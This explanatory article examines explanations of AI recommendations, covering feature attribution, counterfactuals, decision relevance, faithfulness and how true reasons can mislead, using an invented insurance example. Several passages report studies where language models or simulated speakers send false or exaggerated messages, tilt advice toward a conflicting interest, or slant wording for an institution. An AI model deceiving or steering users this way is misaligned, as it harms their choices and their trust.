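# Explanations for AI recommendations: pointing to the feature that decides, and how accurate explanations mislead

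## What is an explanation of an AI recommendation supposed to do?

An AI system makes a recommendation when it compares several options and suggests one, or ranks them, for a person who makes the final choice. Shops use such systems to suggest products, streaming services to suggest films, and hospitals to suggest diagnoses. The system works from features, which are recorded properties of an option or a case, such as a camera's price or a loan applicant's income. Many systems also show the person an explanation, which is an account of why they recommend what they do.

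The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s reasoned from hand-written rules, so they could easily explain a conclusion by printing the chain of rules behind it. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support and Recommender Systems* (Nunes and Jannach, 2017) reviews 217 studies of systems that give advice and notes that non-experts often found these printouts hard to follow. A model that learned from data has no such rules to print, so developers often run a second algorithm on the trained model to work out what influenced its output.

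Researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) use the term for an account of why or how a system produced a specific output from a specific input. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, also include a description of the item that helps the user decide. By their definition, "It is a funny comedy" is an explanation even if the system picked the film because people with similar tastes had liked it. Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, would call that sentence a justification, meaning a plausible reason that may have nothing to do with the algorithm, and reserve "explanation" for an honest account of the mechanism. The distinction is real, but users see both under the same label ("why we recommend this") and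 usually cannot tell which one they are reading, so it makes sense to call both explanations.

### Four forms of explanation

Suppose a shop's system recommends a zoom camera to a customer who is also considering a pocket camera. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

A feature attribution splits the model's score for one case into contributions from its features. For the zoom camera, the average score in the shop might be 0.50, with zoom adding 0.25, price adding 0.12 and weight subtracting 0.05, for a final score of 0.82. SHAP, a widely used method, averages how far the score moves when a feature is added to every possible combination of the others. The resulting contributions add up to the difference between this case's score and the average. LIME, another common method, makes many small changes to the case, records the model's scores, fits a simple linear model to them and uses its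 coefficients to calculate the contributions. Exact SHAP values take a long time to compute when there are many features, so most software approximates them. Martens and colleagues warn that two approximate runs on the same case, with different random seeds, can produce different sets of "important" features.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "If you had put low weight first, we would have recommended the pocket camera." Lending is the usual example. Martens and colleagues imagine a rejected loan applicant who receives a SHAP list of a hundred features but only needed to know that another $200 of income would have secured the loan.

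A contrastive explanation gives the reason for recommending one option rather than a named alternative: "We recommend the zoom camera rather than the pocket camera because it magnifies eleven times and the pocket camera only three." It compares the two cameras without supposing any change to them or to the customer's wishes. The attribution above covers only the zoom camera, so it tells the customer nothing about the pocket camera.

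A narrative explanation gives a reason in ordinary prose, such as "You told us you photograph birds. The zoom camera will bring them close, and its owners praise the battery." Older systems filled in templates or extracted rules from the recommendation model. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how large language models can now write the text directly. The prose may contain an attribution, a counterfactual, a contrast or none of these, and fluent wording makes it hard for the customer to tell which.

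### Aims that pull apart

Tintarev and Masthoff list seven things an explanation might be for:

| Aim | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Reveal the workings of the system |
| Scrutability | Give users a way to correct the system |
| Trust | Make users more confident in the system |
| Effectiveness | Lead users to choices that suit them |
| Persuasiveness | Get users to take up the recommended item |
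| Efficiency | Shorten the time a decision takes |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use |

Different parties care about different aims in this table. The survey *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022) assigns effectiveness to the users, persuasiveness to the providers and transparency to the designers of the model. These aims can conflict. To sell more, for example, a provider may have to highlight the features that promote sales instead of showing how the model works. Most of the studies that Nunes and Jannach reviewed do not explicitly state the purpose of their explanations. Where the two reviewers could infer one, transparency was the most common and effectiveness the second. Only about a fifth of the papers that proposed a technique or tool tested its explanations beyond a toy example.

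People can prefer an explanation that helps them judge less well. Tintarev and Masthoff had 47 people rate digital cameras on a seven-point scale from a short explanation, then rate them again after reading Amazon reviews. The smaller the change in a person's rating, the better the explanation had helped them judge the camera. One group saw the type, brand and price of every camera, another saw the three features each person had marked as most important, and the third saw only a bar chart of review ratings. People rated the personalised explanations higher than the fixed list, at 3.27 against 2.38 on a seven-point scale, but their camera ratings also changed more after they read the reviews, by an average of 1.88 points against 1.14.

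This result has several limitations. Reading reviews is a weak substitute for using a camera, and the reviews leaned heavily positive. About 17% of first ratings in the fixed-list group were refusals to give an opinion, against under 2% in the personal group, and Tintarev and Masthoff left the refusals out of the averages. When they ran a version in which 48 people, again in three groups, watched short films, the personal and impersonal descriptions did about equally well and people no longer preferred the personal one. The camera study therefore shows that people can prefer the explanation that helps them less, but not that they usually do.

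Leaving out drawbacks is also an easy way to raise satisfaction. Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025), in *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, showed 129 people film recommendations with reasons that were either purely positive or ended on a mild drawback, such as graphic violence. The purely positive reasons scored higher on satisfaction, trust and transparency, and even on the statement "The information is sufficient for me to assess the recommended item" (3.44 against 3.18 out of 5), although they mentioned no drawbacks. Nobody in the study chose or watched a film, so we can't tell from it whether the omission did any harm. Several participants complained about ending on a negative, and a drawback in the middle of the sentence might have lowered the scores less.

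Balog and Radlinski asked crowd workers to write film recommendations with one of the seven aims in mind, and had the recipients score each text on all seven. The scores rose and fell together, especially those for persuasiveness and trust. Texts by workers who were trying to help a friend decide well even scored higher on persuasiveness than texts by workers who were trying to persuade (3.27 against 2.86 out of 4), though the groups were too small to settle that difference. These results don't show that the aims rarely conflict in practice, because each recipient gave all seven scores at the same time, before watching any of the recommended films. A reader who likes a text will tend to call it convincing, trustworthy and helpful. Whether it helped depends on how the choice turned out, which a questionnaire given with the recommendation can't measure.

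### Accurate, faithful, decision-relevant, misleading

People judge explanations by their accuracy and faithfulness, which are different properties even though the words sound interchangeable. An explanation is accurate if everything it says about the options is true. It is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the model's output. We can check the accuracy of an explanation for a camera recommendation by looking at the cameras, but checking its faithfulness requires looking inside the system.

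An explanation can be accurate without being faithful to the model, or the reverse. Martens and colleagues give the example of a lender that cites "employment stability" to an applicant when the model does not use that feature. The applicant's job may well be unstable, which would make the statement accurate but not faithful. If the shop's database lists the zoom camera at half its true weight and the model recommended it because of that figure, "we chose it because it is light" is faithful but inaccurate.

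Language models make it easy to produce explanations that are accurate but unfaithful. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which a language model explained film recommendations, sometimes with the recommender's path trace in its prompt (the record of how the recommender got from the user to the film) and sometimes without. The explanations followed the trace when it was provided and otherwise cited films from the user's viewing history. The user had watched those films, but nothing in the prompt showed that they had led to the recommendation. Common scoring methods would not detect the difference. *FIRE* (2025) criticises the field for treating user reviews as the correct explanation and counting how many words a generated text shares with them, which measures little besides resemblance to a review.

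A feature is decision-relevant if the options differ on it enough that knowing it can change which one the user should choose. If both cameras have a 12-megapixel sensor, "we recommend the zoom camera because it has a 12-megapixel sensor" is accurate but gives the customer no reason to prefer it. An arbitrary explanation is an accurate one whose author, human or machine, picked the feature without regard to whether it distinguishes the options.

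An explanation is misleading if it makes the reader more likely to choose the worse option, even if everything in it is true. This can happen without bad intent, but it is also easy to do on purpose, because a single output usually has several correct explanations. Martens and colleagues point out that a provider can pick whichever suits it and still claim to be correct. They imagine a carmaker that blames its self-driving car's accident on road conditions, which were indeed poor, and leaves out the car's delayed brakes.

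### Following and overruling the AI

So far the recommendation itself has been taken as sound. AI systems also recommend the wrong thing, and an explanation that helps a person choose well has to help in those cases too. With two options there are four possible outcomes:

| | User follows the AI | User overrules the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

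Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong, and the opposite error is overruling it when it is right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the two errors to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. The same paper stresses that overreliance is typically unintentional.

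Reliance is a behavior, so it can differ from how much trust people feel. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and argue that trust ratings reveal little about whether people rely on AI appropriately. A person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust it because it tends to agree with them.

Counting outcomes in the table can make blind agreement look like good judgement. If an AI is right in eight cases out of ten and a user always follows it, the user lands in the top left cell eight times without exercising any judgement. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments had participants decide once alone and again after seeing the advice. Researchers can then count how often correct advice turned a wrong decision into a right one, and how often participants kept a right decision despite wrong advice.

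The table also shows why persuading users is a poor substitute for helping them. An explanation that only makes the recommendation more attractive moves people from overruling to following in both rows, so it reduces underreliance but increases overreliance. Whether users gain overall depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its errors are. To do better, an explanation has to affect users differently when the advice is good than when it is bad. Experiments can test whether explanations do this.

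### Two insurance plans

This invented example illustrates the choice of which reason to give. A user must pick one of two health insurance plans, A or B, for the coming year. The figures show what each feature is worth to this user in dollars per year, with a minus sign where the user pays.

| Feature | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Premium | −3,000 | −2,400 |
| Cost of a regular medicine | −300 | −1,800 |
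| Covers the user's doctor | +1,000 | +1,000 |
| Dental care | +200 | +100 |
| **Total** | **−2,100** | **−3,100** |

Both totals are negative because the payments exceed the listed benefits, and plan A is better for this user by $1,000. The user does not know all these figures. An AI system that has them recommends plan A and has room on the screen for a short reason.

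## Which feature decides between two options?

Each plan's total is the sum of four values, one per feature, so plan A's lead over plan B is D, the sum of four differences. If feature i is worth aᵢ to the user under plan A and bᵢ under plan B, its difference is dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ. We can test whether a feature decides the choice by supposing that the plans tie on it and checking which plan then wins.

| Feature | A minus B | A's lead if the plans tied on this feature |
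|---|---:|---:|
| Premium | −600 | +1,600 |
| Cost of a regular medicine | +1,500 | −500 |
| Covers the user's doctor | 0 | +1,000 |
| Dental care | +100 | +900 |
| **All four** | **+1,000** | |

Plan A is better by $1,000. If the medicine cost the same under both plans, B would be better by $500. Making any other row equal would still leave A better, so the medicine decides. This is what decision relevance means for a user who already knows the other three rows, because learning the medicine costs changes the right choice from B to A. If the user learned any other row last, the right choice would already be A.

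As a rule, a feature decides in A's favour when dᵢ is larger than D. A large difference that favours B doesn't count. For example, the premium has the second-largest difference in the table, but it is a reason against recommending A because it favours B. A tied feature can't decide either, however much the user cares about it. This user might refuse any plan that drops the doctor, but that doesn't help them choose here because both plans cover the doctor.

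Several features may pass the test at once, or none may. With differences of +600, +600 and −900, A leads by 300 and loses if either advantage disappears, so each advantage decides the outcome. If the last difference is −200 instead, A leads by 1,000 and still wins if either advantage disappears, but loses if both do. An honest explanation then has to mention both features, and choosing a set of features is harder than choosing one.

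### A correct attribution can put another feature first

A developer who wants a reason for plan A will often run SHAP on plan A's score and report the largest contribution. The method takes its formula from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, give it as

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

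Here n is the number of features, S runs over every combination of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have the plan's own values and the rest have values from a stand-in, commonly the average plan. In an additive score, adding feature i changes the total by the plan's value aᵢ minus the average value mᵢ, whichever features are already in S. The weights in the first bracket add up to 1, so the sum reduces to φᵢ = aᵢ − mᵢ.

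Suppose one plan in five covers the user's doctor. Coverage is worth $1,000, so the average plan scores +200 on that feature. Suppose it also scores −500 on the medicine, −2,900 on the premium and +150 on dental care.

| Feature | Average plan | SHAP for A | SHAP for B | A minus B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Premium | −2,900 | −100 | +500 | −600 |
| Cost of a regular medicine | −500 | +200 | −1,300 | +1,500 |
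| Covers the user's doctor | +200 | +800 | +800 | 0 |
| Dental care | +150 | +50 | −50 | +100 |
| **Total** | **−3,050** | **+950** | **−50** | **+1,000** |

In plan A's attribution, the doctor counts for +800 and the medicine for +200. The explanation "We recommend plan A mainly because it covers your doctor" would be accurate, and also faithful if the system actually adds up these figures. But plan B covers the doctor too, so the explanation gives the user no reason to prefer A.

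The calculation correctly explains why plan A scores above the average plan, but the user isn't choosing between plan A and the average plan. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that every additive attribution needs a reference, something to compare the case against. Common references include a row of zeros, the population average and cases drawn from the training data.

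The developer can choose any reference, including plan B. Xu and colleagues similarly explain house prices by comparing a house with one similar house, as estate agents do, and dividing the price gap among the features. Features on which the two houses match always get zero, and swapping the houses reverses every sign. Their algorithm searches the data for a similar case, but a recommender can skip this step because the alternative the user is considering is already known. If the score is additive, an even simpler method is to run SHAP on both plans and subtract the results, so that the averages cancel, as the last column of the table shows.

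Attributions for the same prediction can also vary with the method used to calculate them. For one house of 1,360 square feet, Xu and colleagues found that the size lowered the predicted price by $97,000 under one Shapley calculation and by $316,000 under another. The first fills in missing features independently of the known ones, while the second uses values that tend to occur with them. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only if the features are independent of each other. They also cite a test of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

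*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compares Shapley variants on matched data and models, and the variant that used the average as a stand-in did poorly on both stability and selectivity. In a text example from *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), random stand-ins reliably ranked "confusing" and "fun" highest but usually gave misleading ranks to "plot" and "but". Better estimation can reduce such errors, but the comparison would still be with the average plan rather than plan B. In the insurance example, the attribution was already exact.

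### Interactions, ties and unknown weights

Real scores are often not additive, because the value of one feature can depend on another. Suppose plan A covers a specialist and the scans the specialist orders, while B covers neither. The user gains $800 from having both and nothing from having only one. B is ahead by $300 on everything else, so A leads by $500. A Shapley calculation with B as the reference gives each feature $400, because a feature adds nothing if it enters first and $800 if it enters second. Neither share exceeds the $500 lead, so by the rule for additive scores neither feature decides. Yet if A dropped either feature, the user would lose the $800 and B would win by $300. When features interact, the only safe test is to change the feature and score the option again.

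A feature on which two options tie can still matter through its interactions with other features. Suppose plan A's low medicine price applies only to prescriptions from a covered doctor. Both plans cover the user's doctor, so a pairwise attribution gives that feature zero, but A's advantage on the medicine depends on it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives matching features no credit, even though those features affect how it evaluates the others. A short explanation can leave the doctor out, unless the user is about to switch doctors.

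If the two options tie overall, every feature that favours A passes the test, since removing it makes B the better option. None of these features matters much, because the user does equally well either way, so it is more useful to tell the user that the options are equally good. The same applies when one option leads by $20 but the estimates could be off by hundreds.

The system often lacks information about how much a feature matters to the user. The table is for a user who takes the medicine all year, saving $125 a month on it under plan A. For someone who takes it for m months, A's lead is 125m − 500 dollars, so A is better only if m is more than four. The system can include that condition in its explanation: "Plan A is cheaper if you need this medicine for more than four months of the year." The doctor needs no such condition, because both plans offer the same coverage, however much it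 matters to the user. A user who gives dental care more weight than it has in the table has more reason to choose A.

### Speakers who aim at beliefs and speakers who aim at choices

Picking a reason by its effect on the choice applies a more general idea in the theory of communication, that a statement should be judged by what the listener will do after hearing it. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) built a game called signaling bandits to separate this aim from the aim of informing people. The name comes from the "bandit" problems of machine learning, in which a player chooses among options with unknown payoffs.

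The game has nine objects, each with one of three colours and one of three shapes. Each colour and shape is worth some number of points. For example, green might be worth 2, blue −2 and a circle 1. An object is worth the sum of its two features. The listener sees three of the objects and must pick one without knowing the values. The speaker knows all the values but can send only one message about one feature, such as "blue is worth −2". The message may be false, but the listener believes it.

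Sumers and colleagues simulated three speakers. The belief speaker's goal is to make the listener's beliefs about the world as accurate as possible. The action speaker's goal is to get the listener to pick the best of the three objects. The combined speaker's goal is to maximise the listener's expected points by changing the listener's beliefs. The results below are averages over all 84 possible sets of three objects.

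| Speaker | True messages | Listener picks the best object | Points in this choice | Points in choices from other sets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Belief | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Action | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Combined | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The belief speaker in effect picks its explanations at random, because every true message removes the same amount of uncertainty. It may well describe green things to a listener who has no green object to choose. The action and combined speakers stick to features that matter for the choice, and their listeners earn about twice as many points. The combined speaker sometimes earns more than the action speaker by steering the listener away from the worst object instead of towards the best, but with only two options, avoiding the worst means choosing the best.

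The gain comes with a loss of truthfulness, as about two thirds of the messages from the action and combined speakers are false, mostly exaggerations. Hearing "Circles are worth 2" makes the listener more likely to choose a circle than hearing the true value of 1, but the listener then overrates circles in later choices. When the simulated speakers had to plan for all nine objects, they became more truthful. A combined speaker who always chose the best available message then sent only true ones, typically that green is worth 2, and its listeners earned 1.28 points per choice on average.

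These were simulations, and people might behave differently. The group tested this in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), where participants acted as guides helping tourists pick mushrooms. In the first experiment, the guides chose from 30 statements, one for each combination of six features and five values. In the second, they saw a single statement whose truth and usefulness conflicted, and used a slider to show how willing they were to say it instead of staying silent.

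The 2023 model scores a statement as λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × truthfulness, minus any penalty for saying it. Relevance is the reward the listener can expect after hearing the statement, and truthfulness is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. A speaker with λ = 0 cares only about truth, and one with λ = 1 only about the listener's reward. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a machine-readable version of the model, lists the values that best fitted people's answers. Without special instructions, λ was 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second, so people weigh both aims and will accept a falsehood if it helps the listener enough. λ was 0.35 and 0.15 when the task stressed truth, and 0.85 and 0.90 when it stressed usefulness.

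A recommender seldom needs that compromise, because it usually has many true statements to choose from. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, gave the mushroom task to language models. When GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo could pick any of the 30 statements, they were always truthful and generally helpful. Several weaker models told more falsehoods when prompted to reason first, and more of those falsehoods were helpful. The models are long out of date, but the result still shows that a speaker in this task rarely has to choose between truth and usefulness. In the insurance example, "your medicine costs $1,500 less" is already enough, and inflating the figure to $2,500 would gain nothing.

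### What a reason is worth to its reader

The difference calculation assumed that the user knows every feature except the one in question. Most users know less than that, and the value of a reason then depends on what they believed before they read it. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, turn this into a measure of how good an explanation is:

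Goodness(m) = Σ π(a | m) R(a) − Σ π(a) R(a)

In this formula, m is the explanation, a is an action the listener could take, and R(a) is its actual payoff. The first sum weights each payoff by the probability that the listener takes the action after hearing m, and the second by the probability without an explanation. The measure is therefore the listener's gain in expected utility from the explanation.

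Suppose a user knows nothing about the two plans, ignores the recommendation and would toss a coin. Their expected result is −$2,600, halfway between the plans. Suppose they also believe any fact they are given and assume the plans are otherwise equal. If they learn the medicine costs, they pick A and end up at −$2,100, a gain of $500. If they learn that both plans cover the doctor, they still toss the coin and gain nothing. If they learn only that B's premium is $600 lower, they pick B and lose $500 compared with the coin toss.

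The measure can be negative because the listener chooses based on their beliefs, while the payoff depends on what is actually true. A true statement always rules out some false possibilities, but those that remain can still favour the wrong option more than before.

Harding and colleagues give a less obvious example. A thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, whose own roof is thatched, asks why. He considers four equally likely possibilities: the thatch alone caused the fire, the drought alone did, it took both, or either would have been enough. In fact it took both, so he should replace his roof. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are both true, and each rules out one possibility. The first rules out the drought alone, which is the only possibility in which he could safely keep his roof. The second rules out the thatch alone, which raises the probability of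 the drought alone from a quarter to a third. Harding and colleagues use the case to show that two answers can be equally informative but not equally useful. The arithmetic also implies that if Bob takes the explanation literally and usually, but not always, picks what looks best, he is slightly more likely to keep his roof after hearing about the drought than after hearing nothing.

The full measure assumes a sophisticated listener, who also learns from what the speaker chose to mention. Harding and colleagues imagine that Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before, and finds him angry. Bob asks Alice why, and she says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew he was late, but he can infer that the birthday isn't the problem, since Alice would otherwise have mentioned it. A fact can therefore be worth stating even if the listener already knows it.

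If a user would follow the recommendation whatever the reason, every reason scores zero for that choice, but reasons still matter for later choices. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares instructions, which name an option, with descriptions, which give the value of a feature. The paper is about people teaching artificial agents, but the same mathematics applies when the machine is the speaker. The speaker in its model weights the current choice by 1/H and future ones by 1 − 1/H, where H is the number of choices the listener will make. For a single choice, instructions earned the highest possible average reward. As H grew, descriptions did better, because an instruction to take the red spotted mushroom doesn't help when later options don't include one.

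With a long enough horizon, the simulated speaker even talked about green, although none of the three available mushrooms was green. So whether a feature is decision-relevant depends on which decisions are counted. Someone who picks an insurance plan every year may gain more from learning to check the medicine list than from any single fact about plan A.

### Should the explanation report the model's reasons instead?

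A serious objection to all of this is that if the designer chooses which reason to show based on how useful it is, the user gets good advice or sales advice presented as an account of how the system works.

An explanation can be decision-relevant but unfaithful when the system's score differs from the user's interests. Suppose the insurance system belongs to a broker, ignores medicine costs and adds $700 to plan A's score because A's insurer pays a commission. The difference between the plans' scores is then −600 + 100 + 700 = +200, so the system recommends plan A. Without the commission, plan B would win by $500, so the commission decides the system's recommendation, even though the medicine cost decides which plan is better for the user. "We recommend plan A because your medicine costs less" is accurate and decision-relevant, and it leads the user to the better plan, but it is unfaithful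 because the system ignored medicine costs.

This does harm in the long run. If plan A raises its medicine price to B's level next year, B becomes the better plan by $500, but the broker's system will still recommend A. A user who believes the system accounts for medicine costs will probably follow the recommendation. Faithful explanations are therefore valuable partly because they help users with later choices, and the goodness measure can count this benefit if it includes those choices.

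Some people need the model's reasons for purposes other than choosing a plan. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (Kim, 2018) gives a hypothetical example in which a bank follows an AI system's advice and denies a Black applicant a mortgage. The bank then submits ten equally qualified fake applications, and the system accepts all five from white applicants but only two of the five from Black applicants. The system had linked African American names to postcodes with high poverty rates. Advice on how to qualify next time might help the applicant, but it would leave the discrimination hidden. The applicant needs to know that a different name would have made approval more likely.

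Kim also worries that deceptive explanations can count as useful. If the aim is just to make more oncologists trust an AI's diagnoses, he argues, hypnotising them would work too. The goodness measure partly addresses this worry because it counts the listener's payoff, which falls when the listener trusts a wrong diagnosis. But a false explanation can still score well if it helps the listener, as the simulated speakers showed. Kim therefore requires the explanation to be reasonably accurate about the AI's internal workings, and the audience to be able to answer what-if questions about it without relying on luck.

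Harding and colleagues have a similar safeguard, since they count "X because Y" as true only if Y actually contributed to X. They borrow an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon: a cisgender man who takes birth control pills doesn't get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. They consider usefulness only afterwards, to choose among the real causes. By this standard, the broker's sentence about the medicine is a false answer to "Why did the system recommend plan A?", because the medicine played no part in the recommendation, though it is a good answer to "Why is plan A better for me?"

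The objection is right about the first question, and an answer to the second should never be presented as an answer to the first. But the second question matters more to a user who has to pick a plan, and a faithful list of everything that moved the score might not answer it. If the system's score matches the user's interests, the same difference calculation answers both questions. If it doesn't, the developer should fix the score, because giving a better-chosen reason would only hide the problem.

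Harding and colleagues also assume a speaker who knows the facts and wants only to help, but a broker's system may not fit that description. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and Amiri-Margavi, 2026) tested language models as advisers whose interests differed from the user's. The models' advice conveyed nearly all the information they had, but it was shifted upwards by a constant amount that tracked their bias. The results were almost the same whether the prompt stressed honesty or the adviser's own payoff. A system with a stake in the sale could name the right feature and still overstate the saving, so someone has to check the figure in its explanation against the plan's terms.

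## How can a true explanation lead to a worse choice?

Checking an explanation against the plan documents would catch an inflated saving, but not a reason that is correct to the dollar and still leads the user to the wrong plan. Suppose the user has seen both premiums and can look up which doctors each plan covers, but doesn't know what the medicine would cost under either plan.

### Four ways to end up with plan B

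The system correctly recommends plan A and adds, "Plan A covers your doctor." The user looks up plan B, sees that it also covers the doctor and has a premium $600 lower, and picks B. They end up $1,000 worse off than under plan A.

Users might have chosen better if the system had given no reason. A user who sees only "We recommend plan A" has to guess why the system recommends the more expensive plan, and may guess that A has some advantage they can't see. If they value that hidden advantage at $900, A looks $300 better and they take it. Once the system gives the doctor as its reason, a hidden advantage seems less likely, because the explanation would presumably have included it. If their estimate falls below $600, they switch to B. This inference is sensible, so careful users are more at risk than those who take plan A without looking up plan B.

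True reasons can also support bad advice. Suppose nobody told the system about the medicine, and it recommends plan B because "Plan B has the lower premium." This explanation is accurate, and it is also faithful if the premium drove the score. But following the advice costs the user $1,000 overall. The user can confirm the premium in seconds and may then feel they have checked the whole recommendation. Martens and colleagues describe a similar risk in medicine, where a doctor follows flawed advice because the explanation matches the doctor's beliefs, even though the underlying model does not.

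Emphasis can mislead even a user who has every figure. Suppose the screen shows that the medicine costs $25 a month under plan A and $150 under plan B. Many people won't add up the columns and will look for the row that matters most. If the explanation names the premium, they may focus on that and give the medicine too little weight. If they count only a fraction w of the difference in the medicine's cost, plan A seems better by 1,500w − 500 dollars a year, so plan B looks better once w falls below a third. A user who learns from this to compare premiums may repeat the mistake every year.

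Finally, a true explanation can mislead by omission. Suppose an AI tells a user, "Plan B has the lower premium, covers your doctor and includes dental care." All three statements are true, but the user's medicine costs $1,500 a year more under Plan B. The user assumes it costs about the same under both plans because they expect the explanation to mention a difference that large.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives an example from lending. A lender tells a rejected applicant to increase her income and reduce her debt, but doesn't mention that time in her current job also counts. She takes a better-paid job, which resets that time to zero, so the lender may reject her again. If she had waited for a raise in her old job, her income and her time in the job would both have increased, and a smaller increase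 in income might have been enough.

An explanation can also hide discrimination by leaving something out, as advice on how to qualify would have done in Kim's mortgage example. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, imagine a bank that refuses a woman a loan and tells her that she would have got it if she earned €100,000 instead of €50,000. This is true, but it leaves out that the bank would have lent to a man on her present salary.

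### How arbitrary explanations arise

A developer may mislead users in this way without intending to, by putting the top feature of an attribution after the word "because". Which feature ranks highest depends on several technical choices that have nothing to do with the user.

One of these is the choice of explanation method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then ran the six-method test that Sarpong and Commey cite, which included LIME and a version of SHAP. One model they tested was a neural network that classified criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven features. Ten of the fifteen pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, so features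 near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

Disagreement was worse for a model that sorted news articles by topic, where each word is a feature. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words had the same rank in both lists. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when the features were large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

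Sarpong and Commey think most such disagreement is unsurprising, because the methods calculate different quantities. They see a fault only when one method with the same settings gives different rankings on different runs. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a short list of intuitive requirements, so better engineering won't produce a single correct ranking. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it doesn't help the user, who sees one feature on the screen and doesn't know which quantity was used to select it.

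The comparison baseline can change the reason too, even where the law requires one. US credit rules oblige lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, in practice no more than four. Barocas and colleagues quote official guidance that suggests two ways to find them. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. Here is an invented applicant scored on two factors:

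| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Income | 20 | 32 | 24 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 14 | 18 |

Compared with all applicants, this person is 12 points short on income and 4 on time in the job, so the main reason is income. Compared with those who just passed, the person is 4 points short on income and 8 on time in the job, so the main reason becomes time in the job. The guidance allows either answer, though Barocas and colleagues say it is unclear whether lenders use these methods.

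Counterfactual explanations avoid averages, but they usually give the smallest change that would reverse the decision, and comparing changes requires a common scale for dollars and years. In another example from Barocas and colleagues, a year in the job is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. Suppose an applicant would qualify with either another year in the job or another $8,000 of income. The first lender would tell her to wait a year, and the second would tell her to earn more. Neither scale reflects how hard each change would be for her. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) acknowledges that one decision has many possible counterfactuals and recommends giving people several in many cases. Yet *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes several types of counterfactual explanation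 and finds that nearly all existing tools produce the same type.

Two equally accurate models can also rate a plan highly for different reasons. Suppose that in the training data, the plans with cheap medicines were also the ones with a wide choice of doctors. A model that relies on medicine prices would then predict users' satisfaction as well as one that relies on the choice of doctors. Both would rate plan A highly, one for its medicine prices and the other for its doctors, and both explanations would be faithful. But unlike the plans in the training data, plan B has a wide choice of doctors and expensive medicines, so only the explanation based on medicine prices helps the user choose between A and B.

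A language model can write a reason without any attribution. If a developer asks it to justify plan A, it can write that A covers the user's doctor and has better dental care. If the developer asks it to justify plan B, it can write that B covers the user's doctor and saves $600 on the premium. Both answers are true. Since the model could have produced a good-sounding reason for either plan, its reason for plan B is no evidence that plan B is better.

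An ordinary business goal is enough to slant such text. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 language model configurations 160 scenarios, including health and financial decisions. Each scenario had three facts for an option and three against. Each model wrote a neutral summary and then another on behalf of an institution that wanted, for example, more people to enrol. The researchers never asked the models to deceive.

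The models barely changed which facts they included. Even in the worst case, summaries tilted towards favourable facts by less than a tenth of one fact. But the models moved favourable facts forward and reworded them, for example by turning a maximum of $8,900 into "just $8,900". On a scale where +1 means a fact's wording favours the institution and −1 means it works against the institution, the average rose by 0.15 to 0.30. The slant therefore came mostly from the order and wording of facts. Omission is probably a bigger problem in a one-line reason, which has no room for six facts. Giannouris and colleagues analysed the texts but did not test how they affected readers' choices.

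### Lying, misleading and paltering

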